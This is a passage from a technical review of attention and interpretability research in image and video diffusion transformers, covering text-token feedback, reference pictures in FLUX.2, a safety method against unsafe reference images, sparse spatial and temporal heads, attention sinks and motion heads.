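The researchers expected position to improve most, since the classifiers' accuracy fell fastest on spatial words. Measured in percentage points, position improved most only in Qwen-Image. Colours or colour attribution improved more in the other three models. Reinjection also kept the classifiers' accuracy stable across layers, which is unsurprising because the method puts back the text on which they are most accurate.

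The gains suggest that later blocks benefit from text closer to the original prompt. They don't show that image content displaced the prompt, because text tokens also change through attention to one another and through the feed-forward layers. Running the same classifiers with weaker feedback from the image would show how much of the loss it causes.

### Reference pictures in FLUX.2

Letting text tokens attend to the image has a clearer use when the user supplies a reference picture. Ge and colleagues tested a small version of FLUX.2 on 2,875 editing tasks whose instructions never named the property under study. For example, the instruction might ask for a chair "in this color" and come with a plain green reference. If the chair came out green, the color must have come from the reference.

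To see what information the text tokens had absorbed, the researchers copied the tokens' vectors from the middle of an editing run into the input of a new run with an empty prompt and no reference image. The new run generated a picture from these vectors. The researchers also used attention knockout to block each route from the reference image, and patched text tokens between edits with different references. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, judged the results, which are shown here as percentages.

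| Result | Colour | Style | Person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible after decoding the text tokens | 100.0 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| Lost when text can't attend to the reference | 86.2 | 97.3 | 45.6 |
| Lost when the image can't attend to the reference | 13.4 | 16.4 | 76.7 |
| Transferred with all text tokens | 92.0 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| Transferred with padding only | 85.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| Transferred with instruction tokens only | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

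Colour and style pass from the reference to the new image mainly through the text tokens, mostly the padding, while a person's identity passes mainly through direct attention from the new image to the reference. Decoding also recovered some trace of the reference scene in 69% to 77% of tasks that added or removed an object, though the judge accepted any visible similarity.

The separation is less clean for identity than Ge and colleagues suggest. They write that blocking the text route barely changes identity, but the judge found a different person in 45.6% of cases. The text tokens may carry general traits, such as apparent age, that help preserve a likeness but can't identify a person on their own. In one example, blocking this route made a girl look younger.

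In another test, the image tokens could never attend to the reference, and the text tokens could attend to it only up to a chosen block. In the examples, the output kept the reference's style if the text tokens lost access after the eighth double-stream block, and its colour if they lost access after the tenth single-stream block. By then, the text tokens held enough information to supply these properties without further access to the reference.

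### Unsafe reference pictures

The direct route from reference to image creates a problem for safety methods that act on the prompt. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, compared attention in FLUX.1-dev and its editing version, FLUX.1 Kontext. In ordinary generation, image-reads-text attention was strong in the first three steps, then gave way to attention within the image. In editing, the new image's attention to the reference stayed dominant in the single-stream blocks for most of the process.

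These are attention weights averaged over 10 prompts, so they don't show what information the reference supplied. In Ge and colleagues' tests on FLUX.2, blocking direct attention to the reference usually left colour intact.

A safety test of image editing gives more practical evidence. Kontext produced 402 images with nudity from 1,039 unsafe cases, and four protection methods that modify the model or its text embeddings still allowed between 390 and 400. The team's own method reduced the count to 151. It finds unsafe patches in the new image by comparing their attention outputs with stored examples, then weakens those patches' attention to the prompt and reference and strengthens their attention to safe parts of the image. Controlling the text is therefore not enough when unsafe content can enter from a picture. However, the method doesn't isolate the direct route, because it changes several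 kinds of attention at once.

### Why trained models keep the feedback

A likely reason is that the feedback is more reliable during training than during sampling. In training, the noisy input is made from a finished picture, and the caption usually describes that picture correctly. If the faint shape of an orange is visible, writing it into the text stream helps the network predict the rest of the orange. During sampling, the input comes from the model's own earlier predictions. If those have already left out the orange, the same feedback helps preserve the mistake.

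If this explanation is right, weakening the feedback should increase the network's error when it denoises real photographs, even if it improves generated images. The settings that minimize training error needn't produce the best samples. Classifier-free guidance, for example, improves samples by deliberately changing the prediction that the network learned to make.

The feedback also contains useful information about the image. Chen and Song (2026), in *Bringing Adversarial Loss to the Text Stream of Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, used it to train a one-step generator. Small classifiers learned to use features from a frozen diffusion transformer to distinguish the generator's images from those of a slower model, and the generator learned to fool them. Using text tokens instead of image tokens in the classifiers improved the text rendered in the images, raising the score on an English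 text-rendering benchmark from 17.9 to 22.3. The GenEval score rose only slightly, from 66.0 to 66.7.

The prompt also affects which information the text tokens collect. When Chen and Song used both kinds of token, the text-rendering score was 45.1 with a prompt to the frozen transformer that described only the lettering, and 17.3 with a full caption. Text tokens that have attended to an image can therefore help check whether it contains what the prompt describes, which is useful to a network refining a partly correct picture.

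Weakening the feedback in a trained model can't show whether that feedback helped the model learn. Testing this would require training two models, identical except that in one the text tokens never attend to the image, and comparing each at its best guidance setting. Tang and colleagues' design already blocks this attention, but it also takes its text representations from every layer of a language model, so comparing it with FLUX wouldn't isolate the effect.

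## Attention across space and time in video models (2025–2026)

To keep a moving dog consistent from frame to frame, a video transformer has to share information between frames as well as within each one. Most recent models do both in the same attention operation, so researchers have looked for layers or heads that specialize in space or in time.

### One sequence or separate layers

A video autoencoder compresses time as well as space. It typically encodes the first frame alone and then turns each group of four frames into one *latent frame*. The transformer cuts every latent frame into patches and puts them in one sequence, row by row and frame by frame. With *full 3D attention*, each patch can attend to every patch in the clip. The openly available models CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo and Mochi also place the text tokens in this sequence, while Wan adds text through separate cross-attention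 layers.

*Factorized attention*, which early video U-Nets used, separates attention into spatial and temporal layers. In a spatial layer, each patch attends only to patches in its own frame. In a temporal layer, it attends only to patches at the same position in all frames. Open-Sora's factorized transformer can process 16 frames of 256 patches each, or 4,096 tokens. Full attention would need 4,096², or about 16.8 million, scores per head, while factorized attention needs 16 · 256² + 256 · 16², or about 1.1 million. However, a patch can't attend directly to an object that was at a different position in the previous frame.

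Suppose a clip has three frames of four patches each. In the grid below, each row is a query and each column is a key. S marks another patch in the same frame, T marks the patch at the same position in another frame, and X marks the patch itself.

```
             frame 1    frame 2    frame 3
             1 2 3 4    1 2 3 4    1 2 3 4
frame 1  1   X S S S    T . . .    T . . .
         2   S X S S    . T . .    . T . .
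         3   S S X S    . . T .    . . T .
         4   S S S X    . . . T    . . . T
frame 2  1   T . . .    X S S S    T . . .
         2   . T . .    S X S S    . T . .
         3   . . T .    S S X S    . . T .
         4   . . . T    S S S X    . . . T
frame 3  1   T . . .    T . . .    X S S S
         2   . T . .    . T . .    S X S S
         3   . . T .    . . T .    S S X S
         4   . . . T    . . . T    S S S X
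```

Patch 2 is token 2 in the first frame, token 6 in the second and token 10 in the third. Each place recurs four tokens later, so attention between the same place in different frames (the T's) forms diagonal stripes, while attention within a frame fills square blocks. A ball that moves from patch 1 to patch 2 and then to patch 3 occupies tokens 1, 6 and 11, so attention between them falls outside the stripes. A head that attends only along the stripes keeps a still background steady but can't follow the ball.

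### Spatial heads and temporal heads

HunyuanVideo takes almost an hour on an NVIDIA A100 to generate five seconds of video, and attention accounts for more than 80% of that time. *Sparse VideoGen* (February 2025) speeds up generation by computing only part of the attention matrix. It divides heads into *spatial heads*, which attend mostly within a frame and its neighbours, and *temporal heads*, which attend mostly to the same position across frames, forming stripes in the attention matrix. Both types also attend considerably to the text and the first frame, so the method always keeps those tokens.

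The same head can be spatial for one prompt and temporal for another, and its type can change between denoising steps, so the method classifies heads during generation. For 1% of a head's queries, it computes the output with full attention, with the spatial pattern and with the temporal pattern, then uses whichever pattern comes closer to the full result. For temporal heads, it also reorders the tokens so that those for the same position in different frames are adjacent. In the toy clip, the order 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 10, ... turns the stripes into blocks, which a GPU can process efficiently.

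The table compares this with using one pattern for every head. PSNR measures how closely each video matches the one from full attention.

| Attention pattern | CogVideoX-v1.5, seconds | PSNR | HunyuanVideo, seconds | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 528 | – | 2,253 | – |
| Spatial in every head | 338 | 23.2 | 1,238 | 21.4 |
| Temporal in every head | 327 | 23.8 | 1,231 | 25.9 |
| Chosen for each head | 232 | 30.0 | 1,171 | 29.5 |

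Choosing the pattern for each head speeds up CogVideoX-v1.5 by a factor of 2.28 and HunyuanVideo by a factor of 1.92. Lower-precision arithmetic raises HunyuanVideo's speedup to 2.33. All three sparse versions use a similar amount of computation, so the higher PSNR from choosing per head is good evidence that heads differ in which tokens they need. It isn't evidence that heads fall into two natural classes, because the method assigns every head to one of two patterns. As with caching, a general quality score reflects little of the difference, since CogVideoX's image quality was 62.4 with full attention and 62.2 with the spatial pattern in every head.

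### Copying attention between videos

*Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, April 2025) reported similar stripes across several models and prompts. The stripes became fainter as the distance between frames grew.

They then copied self-attention maps from one run of Wan2.1 to another. Wan's self-attention contains no text tokens, which avoids the mismatched words that spoil such copying in FLUX. With the maps from a video of a car, a prompt about a running dog produced something close to the original car video. A prompt that only asked for a red car changed the colour and kept the original scene and camera movement. Changing the background to winter also worked, but replacing the car with a truck gave poorer results. This agrees with the image experiments in which attention among image tokens preserved layout.

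Copying the attention maps in one layer at a time usually left the new video almost unchanged, but copying those in layer 3 alone made it resemble the source. Wen and colleagues describe some layers as controlling the camera angle, though this test used one source video and shows an effect on the whole structure of the scene. Separating camera angle from scene structure would require source videos that share a layout but differ in camera movement.

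### Layers that resist sparsity, and sinks

An attention matrix that looks sparse can still be hard to prune. Wen and colleagues computed the full attention matrix in Mochi, a model with 10 billion parameters, and then removed the smallest weights. Removing 10% in every layer made the video visibly worse. By testing single layers, they traced the problem to layers 44 and 45. When they left those two intact, the video stayed reasonably good even after they removed 70% of the weights in the other layers.

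The attention maps of layers 44 and 45 looked no different from the rest, so they don't explain why these layers are sensitive to the removal of small attention weights. Lowering the softmax temperature in layer 44 to 0.2 also shrinks the small weights, yet this usually kept the video's quality high, even though it changed the video greatly. The layer may therefore not need the content of those weights. Removing them may do harm in some other way, for example by changing the scale of the attention output.

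The last four of Mochi's 48 layers also contain attention sinks. In layers 46 and 47, more than 80% of heads consistently concentrate on a single token, and the same heads do this for different prompts. The tokens vary and are scattered across the picture, but most are in the first latent frame, and they have small value vectors. HunyuanVideo showed sinks occasionally, and Wan and CogVideoX showed none.

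Switching off all of Mochi's sink heads, about 4% of the total, did not damage video quality, but switching off the same number of random heads did. This extends Wu and Summa's finding that Stable Diffusion 3 does not need its strongest sinks, though those sinks were text tokens. Whether a sink head is dispensable seems to depend on the model, since disturbing the most concentrated heads in FLUX did more harm than disturbing others.

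Wen and colleagues then reset the last four layers of a Mochi variant and retrained them with the rest of the network frozen. The sinks disappeared, the usual stripes returned, and removing 20% of the weights no longer affected the output. So neither the sinks nor the resistance to sparsity is necessary in those layers. But the rest of the network was already good, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained from scratch could avoid both problems.

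### Following a moving point

In *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, Nam, Son and colleagues (2025) tested which layers track moving objects. They generated 100 videos with CogVideoX-2B and used a separate tracker to follow points through them. For each layer, they compared a point's query in the first latent frame with the keys in each later latent frame and checked whether the best match was where the tracker had found the point.

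Matching that was accurate, confident and strongly influenced the output occurred mostly in a few of the 30 layers, mainly 13, 17 and 21. Some other layers matched points just as confidently but incorrectly, pairing each point with its old location after the object had moved. These layers follow the stripes in the toy grid. As in FLUX, some layers evidently depend much more on position than others.

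Queries and keys gave better matches than features taken after each attention layer, and the matches improved through most of the denoising process. On real videos from the DAVIS dataset, the best layer of CogVideoX-2B tracked points with an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 42.1% for DINOv2. A version fine-tuned to animate still images reached only 16.4%, which Nam and colleagues attribute to its tendency to preserve the first frame with little motion.

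They also guided generation away from what the model predicts when attention between frames is removed in the selected layers. Human raters preferred the motion in the guided videos 85% of the time for CogVideoX-2B and 59% for the larger CogVideoX-5B. This supports the idea that these layers contribute to motion, although guiding a model away from a damaged version of itself often improves the output anyway.

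### Motion heads and structure heads

To copy the movement in one video into another, Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads*, looked for *motion heads* in CogVideoX. They started with heads whose maps resembled the temporal pattern. For each patch i, they found the patch j in another frame that received the most attention and calculated

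displacement(i) = position(j) − position(i)

Displacements from temporal heads agreed better with the measured motion than those from spatial heads. A head that attended only to the same position in other frames would give zero displacement everywhere, so the useful temporal heads must attend to positions off the stripes when something moves.

Their other group, *structure heads*, has attention maps with low *entropy*, meaning that the weight falls on relatively few tokens. The threshold was 7, close to the median. With natural logarithms, that equals attention spread evenly over about 1,100 tokens, so these heads can still attend to many tokens. The method, HALO, adjusts the latents until the displacements in the motion heads match the reference video, and copies the reference's values into the structure heads.

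HALO's motion fidelity score was 66.2 with motion heads, 63.1 with all heads and 53.6 with spatial heads. The advantage over spatial heads is substantial, but the advantage over all heads is harder to interpret, because changing the number of optimization steps from 12 to 10 or 15 lowered the score to 50.1 or 56.0, respectively. HALO also worked in Wan with the same settings. It can fail by matching body parts that don't move alike, which in one case produced a penguin that walks like a bear.

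### How heads specialize during training

In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) followed every temporal head through nine Open-Sora training runs to see when heads become specialized, which a trained model doesn't show. The models had 306 million, 760 million or 1.03 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each size. Because attention is factorized, each head has a 16 × 16 map of which frames attend to which.

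They measured how concentrated these maps were:

concentration = 1 − H / log 16

Here H is the average entropy of a frame's attention weights. The score is 0 if a head attends equally to all 16 frames, 0.75 if it attends equally to two, and 1 if it attends to only one.

In one 760-million-parameter run, average concentration fell from 0.252 to 0.110, but 16 of the 448 heads rose from 0.258 to 0.488. Ha and colleagues selected heads partly for a rise of more than 0.1, so the increase in this group is no surprise. The finding is that such heads exist in every run, even though the average stays flat or falls. These are the results for the four main runs:

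| Model and run | Heads selected | Share of temporal heads | Selected heads in the first block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million, A | 16 | 3.6% | 8 |
| 760 million, B | 23 | 5.1% | 8 |
| 1.03 billion, A | 75 | 12.8% | 10 |
| 1.03 billion, B | 26 | 4.4% | 12 |

The number of selected heads is unstable. In a supplementary comparison that stopped at 38,000 training steps instead of about 95,000, run B of the 760-million-parameter model had 81 selected heads (18.1%). The first block contained selected heads in every run, but the selected heads within that block overlapped between runs no more than chance would predict. One head attended mainly to the next frame in one run and to the previous frame in another.

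Most of the selected heads that the team examined attended either to their own frame or to neighbouring frames. A temporal head that attends only to its own frame moves no information between frames, so a head with highly concentrated attention doesn't necessarily help coordinate motion.

To test what the heads do, the team switched off ten selected heads and, separately, ten random ones, and generated videos for 32 prompts. They measured *warp error*, the mismatch that remains after shifting one frame along the estimated motion to line up with the next. It was 0.0285 in the intact model, 0.0257 without the selected heads and 0.0254 without the random ones. Both ablations also reduced motion, and videos with less motion almost always have lower warp error, so the experiment does not show whether these heads matter for video quality. All nine runs used one small dataset of human actions, so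 the pattern may not hold for large models with full 3D attention.

### Image findings tested in video

Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, found massive activations in Wan2.1, Wan2.2, CogVideoX and LTX-2. As in image models, these were extreme values in fixed channels that hardly depended on the prompt. They were largest in the first latent frame. In later frames they were slightly larger at the edges than inside, by about 10% early in sampling and 2% at the end.

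Cheng and colleagues trace this pattern to the autoencoder. The first latent frame stores a single video frame and carries about a quarter as much content as a later one. The encoder also pads the picture's edges with zeros, and even a video of one colour produced latents with a weaker border.

They then changed the massive channel at these positions in Wan2.1 and measured the next block's updates to the residual stream. Setting the channel to zero made the updates 1.3 to 1.5 times as large, while raising the channel to 2.5 times its maximum roughly halved the updates. This is direct evidence for the layer norm effect that could also explain why Stable Diffusion 3 lost detail without its massive channels.

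Concept maps also work in video, with some changes to the method. Jun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps*, use ConceptAttention's separate stream of concept words in CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo. In each frame, they find the patch whose query best matches the word's key. This patch lies on the right object 95% of the time. They then make the map by comparing that patch's attention output with those of the other patches. Unlike ConceptAttention's maps, this map doesn't depend on which other words the user lists.

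For words such as "walking", the method keeps only the heads whose outputs differ most between frames, assuming that these heads represent motion. But a change of lighting would also make frames differ. To choose layers, the method borrows an assumption from image research that the second-largest eigenvalue of the attention matrix indicates how informative a layer is. The example maps are consistent with this, but they don't show that the selected layers create the motion.

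Researchers have also tested caching in Wan2.1 and skipped layers in HunyuanVideo, but they know less about the text tokens in video models. Wen and colleagues found that most of the attention to text in Mochi and HunyuanVideo goes to the first text token, and that Mochi produced nearly the same video of a blooming flower from that token alone. They conclude that only the first text token matters, but one simple prompt isn't enough to show that. A prompt with several objects and colours would be a better test. The video studies described here also don't examine whether padding stores visual content, as it does in FLUX. In Wan, the text tokens can't receive information from the video, so findings about feedback from image to text don't apply to it.
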